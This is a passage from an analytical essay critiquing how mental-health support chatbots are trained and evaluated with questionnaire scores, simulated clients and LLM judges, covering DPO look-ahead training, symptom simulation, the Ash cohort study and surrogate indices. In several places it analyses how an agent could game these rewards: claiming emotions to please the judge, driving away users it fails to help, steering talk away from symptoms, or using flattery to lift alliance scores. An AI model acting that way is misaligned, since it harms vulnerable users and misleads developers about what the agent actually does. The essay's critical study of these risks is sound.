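2. For each candidate, the client and the agent continue the conversation for five more turns. This is the look-ahead. Baruch and colleagues also trained a version without it.
3. A judge, which is another language model, reads each continued conversation and fills in two questionnaires, one with five items on satisfaction and one with 17 items on the "working alliance". All the answers run from 1 to 5, and the candidate's score is the mean of the two questionnaire averages.
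4. The program records the best-scoring candidate as the winner and the worst as the loser, and keeps the pair if their scores are at least 0.1 apart.
5. The conversation continues from the winning reply.

The look-ahead is needed because a reply can please a client immediately without helping them make progress, while an awkward question may help a few turns later.

The agent then learns from the pairs by Direct Preference Optimization, a common method that compares replies directly and needs no separate reward model. For each pair, training tries to lower this quantity:

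$$L(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid h)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid h)}\right]\right)$$

Here $h$ is the conversation so far, $y_w$ is the winning reply and $y_l$ is the losing one. $\pi_\theta$ is the probability of a reply under the model in training, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is its probability under a frozen copy, normally the model as it was before this round. The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ controls how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the frozen copy. At the start the two models are identical, so the bracket is zero and $L$ is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the winning reply and halves that of the losing one, the bracket becomes log 4, and with $\beta = 1$ the loss falls to 0.22.

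The questionnaire scores don't appear in this formula, so once a pair has passed the filter, a gap of 0.1 counts as much as a gap of 2. The 0.1 threshold is low, although Baruch and colleagues say the filter keeps only clearly distinguishable pairs. If the judge rates one satisfaction item a point higher, the score rises by 1/5 × 1/2 = 0.1, which is enough to pass the filter and can decide which reply the agent learns to prefer. A point on an alliance item adds only 1/17 × 1/2, or about 0.03, so each satisfaction item has 3.4 times the weight of an alliance item.

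The agent was Llama-2-7B, a small open model. GPT-3.5 played both the client and the judge, with a separate prompt for each role. The researchers ran seven rounds of training with the look-ahead and seven without. After each round, the agent held 96 conversations with simulated clients, and the judge scored them on the same two questionnaires.

| Version of the agent | Satisfaction | "Alliance" | Mean of the two |
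|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.52 | 3.39 | 3.45 |
| No look-ahead, round 4 (its best) | 3.97 | 3.59 | 3.78 |
| No look-ahead, round 7 | 3.68 | 3.45 | 3.57 |
| Look-ahead, round 7 (its best) | 4.19 | 3.78 | 3.98 |

Both of the best versions beat the untrained model by more than chance would explain. The final gain of 0.53 is about the same as raising every second answer by one point. The evidence for the look-ahead is weaker, because the two best versions had a statistically significant difference only in the alliance score, and Baruch and colleagues had picked each version as the best of seven on the same kind of test. Without the look-ahead, the agent lost about two thirds of its gain between the fourth round and the seventh.

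The untrained Llama-2-7B was also a very low starting point. It had never learned to follow instructions, so some of the improvement may come from learning to hold a counselling conversation at all, which any current chatbot can do. Both models date from 2023 or earlier, so the results are weak evidence of how much a modern agent would gain.

The judge that picked the winning replies also scored the final test, using the same questions, so the gains, like RLVER's, are not independent evidence of better counselling. Baruch and colleagues discuss the risk that the agent learns superficial features that raise the judge's scores. They argue that using one model as both client and judge is not the main source of this risk, since neither role changes during training and any automated judge can be gamed. That seems right, but it doesn't address the test's lack of independence, which a different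 judge or a few human raters could have fixed.

They also note that the judge's answers had correlated moderately with human ones. In the earlier study, Yosef and colleagues asked a clinical psychologist to answer the same questions about 30 conversations, without saying how skilled each therapist was meant to be. The therapists had instructions to be poor, average or expert, and the poor ones were judgemental by design. Moderate agreement about differences that large is weak support for trusting the judge to choose between two replies from the same agent.

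Conversations also shortened from 43.7 turns to 34.4 in the best version. Baruch and colleagues interpreted this as better focus. But on the same simulation platform, Yosef and colleagues had found that sessions grew longer as the therapist improved from poor to average to expert. The simulated client's instructions let it end the session once it feels satisfied and has learned enough, so shorter sessions may only mean that the agent brought the client to that point sooner.

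### The items behind the "alliance" score

Yosef and colleagues say they took the 17 alliance questions from Hatcher and Gillaspy's paper on the WAI-SR, but the two questionnaires have little in common.

| What the items ask about | Items in the 17-item form | Items in the WAI-SR |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding, warmth, acceptance and closeness | 8 | 4 (the bond) |
| The therapist's own thoughts, feelings and personality | 4 | 0 |
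| Ease and fluency in conversation | 4 | 0 |
| Whether the therapist took charge | 1 | 0 |
| Agreement on goals | 0 | 4 |
| Agreement on tasks | 0 | 4 |

Lin and colleagues describe the original inventory's total as the sum of its bond, task and goal scores. A therapist who is warm but never settles what the client wants to change would therefore do badly on two thirds of the inventory, but could get full marks on the 17-item form. Calling the form's result a working alliance makes it sound like the original measure, which has been used in decades of research on treatment outcomes. None of that research used the 17-item form.

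Some of the items would be odd targets for any support agent. Motivational interviewing is collaborative, yet on one item the therapist scores higher for taking charge of the conversation. On others, it scores higher for sharing its feelings or telling the client when it was happy or sad. An agent could raise those scores by claiming emotions, which might strengthen a lonely user's attachment without helping with smoking or weight. Baruch and colleagues don't report whether their agent learned to do this.

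The answers also become an outside observer's opinion instead of a client's report. The items use the client's voice ("The therapist seemed to understand me"), but the prompt that Yosef and colleagues published gives the judge the role of a professional therapist rating someone else's session. The prompt also includes examples of good and bad responses for each item.

In an earlier project, the simulated client completed the real forms. Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2024) describe this method, ClientCAST, in *Towards a Client-Centered Assessment of LLM Therapists by Client Simulation*. They extracted client profiles from 300 transcripts of counselling videos and told a model to play each client. The model then answered five questionnaires, including the WAI-SR and the Session Rating Scale. When it answered them about the original human sessions, its scores for alliance and session outcome clearly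 separated the sessions that experts had labelled high-quality from the low-quality ones, but its scores for how positive the client felt did not. The researchers argue that this is reasonable because a client exploring a painful subject may feel worse in a good session.

ClientCAST was used as a test, not as a reward, and it was checked only on whether it could tell good counselling from bad, which is much easier than ranking two competent replies. Chatbots of the time received alliance scores comparable to those of the human therapists. Either the chatbots were already good at building a relationship in one session, or the simulated clients were easy to win over.

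A single conversation may also be too little to base WAI-SR ratings on. In *Training language models in simulation for psychiatric intake* (2026), clinicians who played patients marked every WAI-SR item as not applicable after 50 of 120 interviews.

### Clients who are too easy to help

*Interactive Agents* (2024) compared real counselling sessions with sessions in which language models played both counsellor and client. A third model scored all of them on an observer version of the alliance inventory. The simulated sessions got higher average scores on all three parts, and their scores varied less.

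| Part of the inventory | Real sessions, mean (SD) | Simulated sessions, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|
| Goals | 5.51 (0.74) | 6.05 (0.27) |
| Tasks | 5.70 (0.69) | 6.19 (0.42) |
| Bond | 5.81 (0.51) | 5.95 (0.19) |

The simulated counsellors may have been better, but the narrow spread of scores looks suspicious, because even an excellent counsellor meets some clients who don't like them. A judge biased towards text written by language models would also give the simulated sessions higher scores.

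Sabour, Ng and colleagues (2026) argue in *PATIENTACT* that evaluations of AI therapists are inflated, in large part because simulated clients reveal painful things too early, accept every new way of looking at a problem and resolve in one session what takes real people months. The client instructions in Preference Tree Optimization create a similar problem. Yosef and colleagues' example prompt describes a reluctant young smoker who will become more cooperative and motivated as the session goes on. A third of the 96 profiles include this rising cooperation, so those clients improve partly because of their instructions, however the agent behaves.

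PatientAct tries to make a simulated client's progress depend on trust in the therapist. Trust starts at 2.5 on a scale from 1 to 4, and each part of the client's history has a trust level needed to reveal it. For example, the client will mention poor sleep early but hold back a childhood rejection. After each exchange, the program raises or lowers trust by 0.25 or 0.5, depending on how the therapist's message would affect that particular client. If the therapist asks about something too soon, the client may give a one-word answer, change the subject or push back.

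Annotators with a background in psychology read 80 conversations without knowing which system had produced them. They gave PatientAct 4.15 out of 5 for behaving like a real client, compared with 3.52 for the best of three earlier simulators. For the quality of its resistance, the scores were 3.82 and 3.15. This is reasonable evidence that developers can build less compliant clients. Sabour and colleagues' claim about inflated evaluations is plausible, but they did not test whether an AI therapist scores lower, or learns better habits, with these clients.

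GPT-5.4 also rated the study's conversations under the same guidelines as the human raters, but its ratings correlated only weakly with theirs (0.09 to 0.37). When the researchers removed the part of PatientAct that works out the client's emotional reaction and behaviour, the human ratings fell on all five qualities and the model's ratings rose on all five, so a developer who relied on the model would have chosen the worse simulator. GPT-5.4 was rating clients, not therapists, but it is a far stronger model than GPT-3.5, which supplied every score in Preference Tree Optimization.

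### Symptom scales before and after a chat

The alliance forms at least cover the conversation that has just ended. *EmoAgent* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) instead gave simulated users symptom scales, to test whether chatbots that play fictional characters worsen vulnerable people's mental health. The study used four popular Character.AI characters, including a possessive demon and a domineering chief executive called Alex Volkov. GPT-4o played users with depression, delusions or psychosis. It filled in a scale, chatted with a character for ten rounds and filled in the scale again with the chat in its input.

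Depression scores on the PHQ-9 rose in 34% of chats under one of the platform's conversation styles and in 45% under the other. Scores rose in all 24 chats with Alex Volkov in the second style, and in seven of them the rise was at least 5 points, the usual threshold for a change that matters. Scores on the delusions scale rose in more than 90% of chats under both styles.

These figures are hard to interpret. Qiu and colleagues count any rise as deterioration, even a single point, and they did not compare the results with chats with an ordinary, neutral partner. Delusion scores rose in nearly every conversation with four very different characters, so part of the increase may come from the way the model fills in the form a second time. The transcripts do contain worrying replies, including harsh ones and ones that encourage withdrawal from other people, but the scores don't measure how much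 harm these would do to a real user.

The larger problem is that the PHQ-9 covers the past two weeks, so one short chat should barely change an accurate total. If a simulated user's total rises by 5 points after the chat, the model has instead estimated something like how the conversation would leave such a person feeling. That estimate may be useful, but it is a proxy for mood worded like a clinical scale.

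EmoAgent also includes a safeguard that learns from these scores. After every three turns, it analyses the conversation and sends the character advice on how to respond. The researchers ran a set of chats, picked out those in which the PHQ-9 score rose by at least 3 points, and had a model acting as a psychologist list what went wrong. They then added the lessons to the safeguard's instructions. The scores were used to select these chats, but not as a reward in a training formula.

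With the safeguard on, rises of 5 points or more disappeared in both of the riskiest combinations of character and style, even before the first round of lessons. But Alex Volkov's starting rate was 9.4% in this experiment, compared with 29.2% for the same character and style in the first, and Qiu and colleagues don't explain the difference. If repeating the experiment can change the rate by that much, a fall from 9.4% to zero is encouraging but not conclusive. The lessons also came from the same simulated users and scale that were used to test them.

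### How simulated patients fill in the forms

All these systems rely on a model answering a questionnaire roughly as a patient would. *The Average Patient* tested this by giving 17 models a one-line description, such as a person with moderate depression, and comparing their answers to each item with those of real people. The real PHQ-9 answers came from 41,714 adults in a national American health survey, and the real GAD-7 answers came from 31,132 adults in another.

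Simulated patients tend to have high totals, which would make a simple comparison with real patients misleading. Someone with 25 points out of 27, for example, can't have answered "not at all" to any item, because a single zero limits the total to 24. The researchers therefore compared simulated forms only with real forms that had exactly the same total, so any remaining difference is in how the points are spread over the symptoms.

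Their explanation, the average-patient hypothesis, is that a model given only a label, such as "moderate depression", assigns each symptom the score that usually goes with that label. Every PHQ-9 item is a core symptom of depression, so the model would score all nine the same. A "mild" form would be all ones, for a total of 9, a "moderate" form all twos, for 18, and a "severe" form all threes, for 27. The invented forms below all add up to 18.

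| PHQ-9 item | Real person A | Real person B | Simulated A | Simulated B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Little interest | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 2. Feeling down | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| 3. Sleep | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4. Tiredness | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 5. Appetite | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 6. Feeling like a failure | 2 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| 7. Concentration | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 8. Slow or restless | 1 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| 9. Thoughts of death or self-harm | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
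| **Total** | **18** | **18** | **18** | **18** |

To measure variation, the researchers took two forms with the same total and added up the differences between them, item by item:

$$D(t) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{k=1}^{9} |X_k - X'_k| \right]$$

$X_k$ and $X'_k$ are the answers to item $k$ on two randomly chosen forms with the same total $t$. In the example, the two real people differ by 8 points, four times the 2-point difference between the two simulated people.

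Among PHQ-9 forms with totals from 15 to 24, the simulated patients from any one model varied 3.0 to 8.6 times less than real people. In at least 99% of the simulated forms, the patient had all of the first eight symptoms to some degree, so "not at all" almost disappeared. Only about half of the real people had all eight. Simulated patients also varied less than real people on questionnaires about post-traumatic stress, obsessions, eating disorders and physical complaints.

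The prediction about totals was less exact. The median total was 12 for mild depression, 17 for moderate, 21 for moderately severe and 25 for severe, so the models didn't simply score every item as one for a mild case. Totals for the first three labels were mostly above the PHQ-9 band of the same name, and a simulated patient described as mildly depressed would usually screen positive for major depression.

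Playing a patient may be an unnatural task, but people seem to do it better than the models. The researchers compared the models with an existing study in which 39 healthy students pretended to have been injured in order to get a tuition discount. On a 20-item scale of post-traumatic symptoms, these students answered "not at all" 0.90 times as often as genuinely injured students with the same totals, a difference that could be chance. None of the 17 models exceeded 0.37 times, even when told to play a truly injured student. People who pretend to be ill seem to know that nobody has every symptom. The gap between the students and the models is wide, although the human groups were small and came from a single study.

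There were earlier signs of this. In the ClientCAST experiments, Wang and colleagues noticed that simulated clients displayed loosely worded symptoms, such as feeling nervous or on edge, even when their profiles didn't include them. Shen and Han (2026) studied four open models, in work summarised in *The Average Patient*, and found that the models' answers to the PHQ-9 and GAD-7 were highly consistent from item to item. But on most PHQ-9 items, a simulated person tended to answer differently from a real survey respondent at the same overall level. High consistency usually counts in a questionnaire's favour, and Yosef and colleagues used Cronbach's alpha, which measures it, to support their judge's ratings. But a model that bases every answer on one general impression will get a high alpha whether or not the impression is right.

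The pattern also appears in surveys that aren't about illness. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (*Plausible but Not Valid*, 2026) gave 37 models the profiles of real Lithuanian employees and a 68-item survey about their work. The models used a narrower range of answers than the employees did, and a simple program could almost always tell the models' answers from the employees'.

Better prompts help somewhat. In tests on seven models, a one-line description typically produced 16% of the variation found among real people with the same totals. Telling the model that patients differ raised this to 29%, and showing it five real answer sheets raised it to 48%. Detailed patient descriptions from two published simulators reached about 40%. Larger models were not reliably better, and none of the 52 configurations tested, including some with reasoning switched on, exceeded 57%.

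The choice of description had a much larger effect on item 9. Real people with totals from 15 to 24 reported some thoughts of death or self-harm in 42% of cases. Simulated patients did so in 84% to 100% of cases with the one-line description, depending on the model, and in 0% to 20% with a set of published counselling intake forms. A developer could therefore train a support agent on clients who nearly all report such thoughts, or who hardly ever do, without intending to.

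The most effective remedy was to give each simulated patient a form completed by a real person as private background, so that the model no longer had to invent the symptoms. An interviewer program then asked about each symptom, and a model filled in a PHQ-9 from the transcript. These interviews recovered half to two thirds of the variation in the original forms. The simulated patients still overstated mild symptoms. When the real person had answered "several days", the model rating the transcript scored the symptom higher 91% of the time, and human raters did so 75% of the time.

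Even so, the real profiles made it possible to test whether an agent notices which symptoms a patient lacks. Simulated patients given a real profile lacked about 19% of the first eight symptoms, so an agent that reported every symptom in every patient would be right 81% of the time. The researchers' agent was right 96% to 98% of the time. The usual simulated patients, who are given only a severity level, lacked almost none of the symptoms, so the two agents would score about equally well on them.

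*The Average Patient* studied how simulated patients describe their symptoms at one point in time, not how their scores change after a conversation with a support agent, so any conclusion about rewards is an inference. But if a model answers all nine items from one impression of severity, a small change in that impression could shift every answer. If an encouraging chat led the model to treat a client as mildly instead of moderately depressed, the total would drop from 17 to 12, going by the medians. That is the 5-point improvement clinicians look for, but it would occur without any change in the client's past two weeks.

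This tendency would also hide useful but narrow help. An agent that persuades a client to keep regular hours might lower the sleep score by two points and the tiredness score by one, and change nothing else. A simulated client with a single level for all its symptoms may report this as no change or as a general recovery. Training would then favour replies that make the client sound better overall over replies that solve a particular problem. An agent could also learn to assume that every user has every symptom, because its simulated clients would rarely have only some of them.

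A reward based on improvement needs two completed questionnaires, one from before the conversation and one from after. Real symptom profiles would make only the first more realistic, because they show how actual people answer before a conversation. To fill in the second realistically, the simulator would need data on how such people's answers change in the weeks after talking with a support agent, and only follow-up of real users can provide that.

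## A year of questionnaires from users of the chatbot Ash

Slingshot AI, a New York company, makes a support agent called Ash and has followed some of its users for a year with the PHQ-9, the GAD-7 and the WAI-SR. The study used the answers to evaluate Ash, not to train it. Developers who want to train on such answers can still learn from the study how many scores real users provide, how late the scores arrive, and how hard it is to trace a better score to anything the agent wrote.

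### Design and results

Hull, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mental Health Generative AI is Safe, Promotes Social Health, and Reduces Depression*, recruited American adults through advertisements on Meta. Participants had to score at least 10 on the PHQ-9 or GAD-7 at the start and return at least one later questionnaire. The researchers excluded people with psychotic disorders, severe addiction or active suicidal thoughts that called for urgent help. Of 1,808 user records, 299 met all conditions.

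Participants used Ash as much or as little as they liked. They filled in the questionnaires at the start and after two, four, six and ten weeks. A September 2026 version of the paper adds results after six and twelve months.

| Time | Forms returned | PHQ-9, mean (SD) | GAD-7, mean (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 299 | 15.45 (4.95) | 13.06 (4.39) |
| 6 weeks | 217 | 10.78 (5.99) | 9.46 (5.45) |
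| 10 weeks | 159 | 10.21 (6.11) | 9.41 (5.40) |
| 6 months | 197 | 9.78 (6.41) | 8.79 (6.06) |
| 12 months | 185 | 9.41 (6.43) | 8.91 (5.88) |

The average PHQ-9 score was 4.7 points lower after six weeks and 6.0 points lower after a year. Hull and colleagues report these drops as effect sizes of 0.80 and 0.98, which would be large in a trial that compared two groups. This study had no control group, so its effect sizes compare users with their own earlier scores and include any recovery that would have happened without Ash.

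Ash's developer, Slingshot, also ran the study. Three of the five authors are current or former Slingshot employees, a fourth holds advisor shares in the company, and the fifth has a research grant from it.

Results varied widely between users. The researchers used a statistical model to sort participants by how their depression, anxiety, activity and social support changed together over the year. It put 111 people (37%) in an improving group, 17 (6%) in a rapidly improving group and 171 (57%) in a group the researchers call non-responders. That last label is probably too harsh, because if the 171 had not improved at all, the other 128 would have needed an average fall of about 11 points on the PHQ-9 to produce the overall result at six weeks.

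WAI-SR scores averaged 44.8 out of 60 after two weeks, 46.0 after four and 47.6 after six. Hull and colleagues consider these scores comparable to traditional care. Some of the rise may be because users who disliked Ash stopped answering. At two weeks, the rapidly improving group gave Ash an average of 52.8, the improving group 47.4 and the non-responders 42.3.

### Recovery without Ash

Many people with depression feel better after a few weeks even without treatment. In the trial of Therabot, another therapy chatbot, the average PHQ-9 score in the untreated control group fell by 2.63 points by the end of the treatment period and by 4.22 points by the follow-up, according to the National Elf Service's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms*. The two studies recruited different people, so subtracting one fall from the other would not give Ash's true effect. But the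 comparison suggests natural recovery could account for half or more of Ash users' improvement in the first weeks.

Some of the fall is also a statistical effect called regression to the mean. Symptoms go up and down, and people tend to look for help when they feel unusually bad. Their next score will then be lower on average, even if nothing about their lives has changed. If $\mu$ is the average score in the population they come from and $r$ is the correlation between two scores a few weeks apart, the expected second score after a first score of $x_1$ is roughly:

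$$\mathbb{E}[x_2 \mid x_1] = \mu + r\,(x_1 - \mu)$$

Suppose the average score among people who might use a support agent is 10, and the correlation between first and second scores is 0.7. Someone who joins with a score of 16 has an expected second score of 10 + 0.7 × 6 = 14.2, a fall of 1.8 points without any treatment.

The study's entry rule probably added little to this effect. Another Slingshot study, *Fine-tuning LLMs for Passive Depression Severity Estimation from AI Mental Health Dialogue* (Tieleman, Bell and colleagues, 2026), found that 82% of the Ash users it analysed had scored 10 or more on the PHQ-9 before their first conversation. When people choose to download a support agent likely matters more than the cut-off.

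The early timing of the improvement is consistent with regression to the mean. In Hull and colleagues' model, PHQ-9 scores fell 2.8 points more in the first two weeks than in the next two, and 2.6 points more than in the two weeks after that. An agent that helps quickly would also produce an early drop, and without a control group the study can't separate the two effects.

So if a trainer used the fall in a user's score as the reward, conversations with people who joined at a low point would get high rewards whatever the agent wrote. Subtracting the average reward, as the baseline $b$ does in the policy-gradient formula, removes the average recovery but not the extra fall among people who started with high scores. To remove that as well, the baseline would have to depend on the starting score. A simpler solution is to randomly assign users to two versions of the agent, because natural recovery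 and regression to the mean then affect both groups equally.

### One score for about 160 messages

Participants sent Ash an average of 82.2 messages a week in 3.17 sessions, or about 493 messages in 19 sessions over six weeks. In that time, a user who returned every form provided three follow-up PHQ-9 scores. A trainer would therefore have one score for about every 164 messages, or about every six sessions.

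The score also comes late, because each form covers the previous two weeks. The first form after the start describes the user's first two weeks with Ash. If a suggestion about sleep on day 12 works at once, it can improve only the last two or three nights of that period, which may not be enough to change an answer from "nearly every day" to "more than half the days". The benefit would show up on the second form, and training would credit it to the replies from the second two weeks.

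The scores from six and twelve months are even harder to use. They are closest to what a user cares about, but the study tracked use of Ash only for the first six weeks. The developer will also probably have replaced the model those users talked to by the time the twelve-month scores arrive.

Even if the score arrived promptly, it would be unclear which of the 164 replies had helped. Computer scientists call this the credit assignment problem. *From Outcomes to Actions* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies it in language models that carry out tasks over many turns, such as multi-step searches. When all the replies share a single reward, as in the policy-gradient formula, the training signal for each reply gets noisier as the number of turns grows, because the final result also depends on everything the model does later. In the paper's experiments, a popular method that shares the reward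 this way became unstable in long interactions. A method with a critic, a second network that estimates future reward as in SupervisorBot, was more stable but slower.

Jiang and colleagues propose grouping actions by meaning, so that evidence about one reply also counts for replies with the same intent but different wording. A support agent would need something like this because it almost never writes the same reply twice. Hull and colleagues had a language model list the therapeutic techniques in 606 Ash conversations, and 98% of the 37,453 phrases it produced occurred only once.

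The researchers then grouped these phrases into ten clinical techniques, such as planning activities, testing beliefs and calming exercises. They trained classifiers to find the techniques in the transcripts and tested whether users' scores were better after a fortnight in which Ash had used a technique with them more than usual. This is a modest form of credit assignment, since it covers ten kinds of reply instead of thousands of individual replies. No link between a technique and either the PHQ-9 or the GAD-7 remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

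The result doesn't show that the techniques are useless, since each person contributed at most three fortnights of data. The analysis could hardly have detected an effect of empathy or encouragement, because Ash expressed one or the other in about 96% of the segments, so there were almost no conversations without them to compare. Reinforcement learning has the same limitation, because it learns from differences between replies and cannot evaluate something the agent always does.

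### Users who stop answering

After six weeks, 73% of the participants returned the form, and after ten weeks 53% did. These figures overstate the response rate because the 299 participants exclude anyone who never returned a follow-up form.

Forms are often not missing at random, which can distort the results. Tieleman and colleagues cite earlier research in which people whose depression didn't improve stopped filling in the PHQ-9 sooner than those who got better, so the available scores made the improvement look larger than it was.

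Suppose 60 of an agent's 100 users improve by 6 points each and the other 40 don't change. The true average improvement is 3.6 points. If all the improved users return the second form but only half of the others do, the average among the returned forms is 360 / 80 = 4.5 points. If none of the others return it, the average is 6 points. An agent rewarded on this average could raise its reward from 3.6 to 6 by driving away the people it fails to help.

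Hull and colleagues looked for this pattern and found no clear sign of it. A user whose last score during treatment was five points worse had about 1.4 times the odds of missing later forms, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.9 to 2.3. The data are therefore consistent with both no effect and a strong tendency for unimproved users to miss later forms.

When the researchers sorted users into groups, they did allow for the possibility that people drop out because they aren't improving, by using the pattern of missing forms to help estimate each person's likely course. An earlier version of the paper, with follow-up only to ten weeks, assumed that forms were missing at random once the other answers were taken into account. It classed 48% of users as non-responders, compared with 57% in the later version. The longer follow-up and other changes to the model may explain part of the difference,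 but it shows how much an agent's measured results can depend on assumptions about people who drop out.

In a training run, the developer would have to decide how to score each missing form. Counting it as no improvement would punish the agent when users recovered and no longer needed it, while ignoring it would reward the agent for losing users who had not recovered. Contacting a random sample of the people who left would be fairer, but it is slow and costs money.

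### How many users a comparison takes

Suppose the developer gives up on judging single replies and only wants to know which of two versions of Ash works better. It assigns users to the versions at random and compares their average PHQ-9 scores after six weeks. The number of completed forms it needs for each version is:

$$n = \frac{2\,(z_{0.975} + z_{0.80})^2\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2} = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times 5^2}{1^2} \approx 392$$

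Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the scores and $\delta$ is the smallest difference the developer wants to detect. The value 1.96 keeps the risk of a false alarm at 5% when the versions are equally good. The value 0.84 gives the comparison 80% power, which is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of size $\delta$. With a standard deviation of 5 points and a difference of 1 point, the developer needs about 390 users per version.

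A standard deviation of 5 matches the scores at the start of the Ash study, but by week six it was 6, which raises the requirement from 390 to about 560 users per version. Adjusting for each user's starting score would lower this to about 420 if starting and final scores had a correlation of 0.5. Only 73% of participants returned the form at six weeks, so even to end with 390, the developer would need to start with about 540 users per version.

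If half of the 217 people who returned the questionnaire had used one version of Ash and half another, the comparison could have detected only a difference of about 1.9 points or more. That is slightly more than the 1.7-point improvement at which British patients with moderate symptoms tended to report feeling better.

A company with many thousands of users could run such comparisons routinely, but only eight six-week comparisons would fit in a year if run in sequence. Training requires detecting much smaller differences. A new way of asking about sleep might lower PHQ-9 scores by a tenth of a point. The number of users needed is inversely proportional to the square of the difference, so testing this one habit of the agent would take about 39,000 users per version.

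### Shorter forms and estimates from the chat

The simplest way to get more scores is to ask more often. If Ash asked only the first two PHQ-9 items every day, a user who always answered would give 42 short scores in six weeks instead of three long ones, or about one for every 12 messages.

But a question about today is close to the mood rating it was supposed to replace. Frequent questions also tire people. Tieleman and colleagues cite research in which longer and more frequent questionnaires led to more careless answers, and people responded less over time. In their own data, 7% of users gave the same answer to every item of the PHQ-9, although some may have meant it.

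Tieleman and colleagues trained Qwen 3.5 27B, an open language model, to read a user's first week of conversations with Ash and estimate the PHQ-9 score the user had reported before starting. On 422 users whose data was not used in training, its estimates were off by 4.0 points on average and had a correlation of 0.67 with the reported scores. This is accurate enough to help find users who may be severely depressed and have not filled in the questionnaire.

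The model's estimates would make a poor reward because they are pulled towards the average user, who is quite depressed. Of the 29 users who had reported minimal symptoms, the model classified one correctly and rated ten others as moderately depressed or worse. Its estimate for a user who recovered completely might therefore improve only somewhat. As with CARE, the results also don't show whether the model would detect a change in one person.

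Low scores were also the least consistent with what users told Ash. Tieleman and colleagues had a language model check the forms against the conversations, and it found direct contradictions for 10% of all users but 33% of those with minimal scores. Some people who report almost no symptoms on the form go on to describe serious ones to Ash. A trainer who rewards low scores would therefore be relying most on the least trustworthy part of the scale.

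An estimate from the chat also depends on text that the agent helps to produce. If an agent steered users away from talking about sleep, guilt and hopelessness, the transcript would contain fewer signs of depression, and the agent's estimated results would improve.

### Predicting later scores from early ones

Economists have the same problem when they want to know how a training programme affects people's earnings ten years later. Athey, Chetty and colleagues (2025), in *The Surrogate Index*, propose combining several early measurements into a forecast of the late outcome. They first use data on people for whom both are known to estimate the average late outcome for each combination of early results:

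$$\mu(s, x) = \mathbb{E}[\,Y \mid S = s,\; X = x\,]$$

$Y$ is the late outcome, $S$ is the early measurements, and $X$ is what was known about the person at the start. The forecast $\mu(s,x)$ is called the surrogate index. In a new experiment, the researchers calculate this index for everyone and compare the two groups' averages without waiting for $Y$.

As an invented example, data from a support agent's past users might give this formula for forecasting the PHQ-9 score at week six: 7 + 0.6 × the PHQ-9 score at week two − 0.1 × the WAI-SR score at week two. If users of the old version average 12 on the PHQ-9 and 45 on the WAI-SR at week two, their forecast is 7 + 7.2 − 4.5 = 9.7. If users of the new version average 11 and 47, theirs is 7 + 6.6 − 4.7 = 8.9. The developer would predict at week two that the new version will lower the week-six score by 0.8 points.

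Athey and colleagues tested the method on a job programme for welfare recipients in Riverside, California. A randomized trial had found that the programme raised employment by 6.4 percentage points on average over nine years. The method gave an estimate of 6.1 points from the first year and a half of results, using forecasts fitted on data from three other places. Assuming that the early effect would last gave 11.7 points, which was too high because the programme's benefit faded.

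The method depends on three assumptions. The comparison between the two groups must be fair, which random assignment ensures. The early measurements must capture every way the treatment affects the late outcome. And the relation between early and late results must be the same in the new group as in the older data.

The second assumption is where a support agent is most likely to fail. In the simplest case, where the late outcome depends on one early measurement in a straight line, the true effect of the new version has two parts:

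$$\tau = \gamma\,\Delta S + \delta_{\text{direct}}$$

$\Delta S$ is the change in the early measurement, $\gamma$ is the change in the late outcome that normally goes with each point of $\Delta S$, and $\delta_{\text{direct}}$ is the effect on the late outcome that bypasses the early measurement. The surrogate index includes only $\gamma\,\Delta S$. If a new version of the agent raises alliance scores through flattery, this term predicts less depression. But if the flattery also keeps users from facing their problems, the direct effect makes depression worse, and the forecast can have the wrong sign, which statisticians call the surrogate paradox.

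Athey and colleagues give an example from advertising. People who click on an informative advertisement often go on to buy the product, so clicks predict sales. Clickbait also gets clicks, but they don't lead to sales. Athey and colleagues recommend using several early measurements because it is harder to game all of them at once.

Hidden differences between users can also bias the forecast. Someone with supportive friends may both like the agent more and recover faster, so the data from past users will exaggerate how much improving the agent's rating speeds recovery. *Nonparametric Jackknife Instrumental Variable Estimation and Confounding Robust Surrogate Indices* (2024) warns that such confounding leads to overestimates of long-term effects, even when the early measurements capture every way the treatment works.

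Technology companies have tested early signals far more often than health researchers have. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, examined experiments at Netflix and found that forecasts based on the first 14 days led to the same statistical conclusion as results after 63 days about 95% of the time. But the forecasts identified only 65% to 79% of the changes that turned out to be improvements.

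Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, report on a workshop with 26 experts, most of them from online platforms. The participants agreed that early and late effects rarely point in opposite directions, but named changes to content quality as one exception. When Facebook stopped demoting clickbait and similar material for a random group of users, those users were more active after a month but less active after two years. An agent that flatters instead of helping may be closer to this exception than to the typical experiment, although the companies measured activity, not health.

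The participants also described how a good early signal can stop predicting later outcomes once people try to raise it. A company might find that users who are active after seven days tend to be active after sixty, and then send everyone a notification on day seven. Activity that day rises but no longer predicts much. Reinforcement learning automatically pushes up the signal it is trained on, which can cause the same problem. A developer who trains on a surrogate index would have to keep collecting late scores from users of each new version and refit the forecast whenever it became less accurate.

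### Learning while the results come in

A surrogate index produces one forecast at a fixed time. *Impatient Bandits* (Zhang, Baldwin-McDonald and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to keep revising the forecast as results arrive. A bandit is a program that repeatedly chooses among several options and learns from the results which is best. The paper's bandit recommends podcasts on Spotify to increase the number of days on which a listener returns to a show within 60 days.

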